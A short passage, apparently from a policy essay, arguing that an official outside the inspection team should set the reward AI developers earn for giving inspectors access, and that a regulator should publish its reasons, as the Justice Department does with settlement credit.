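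An official or committee outside the inspection team should decide on the reward, using facts about access supplied by the inspectors. Inspectors who have spent weeks in a developer's offices may feel grateful to staff who helped them or resentful towards staff who didn't. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the Justice Department's new policy encourages prosecutors to explain in each settlement why a company received the amount of credit it did. An AI regulator could do the same, so that other developers would know which disclosures had earned the reward.
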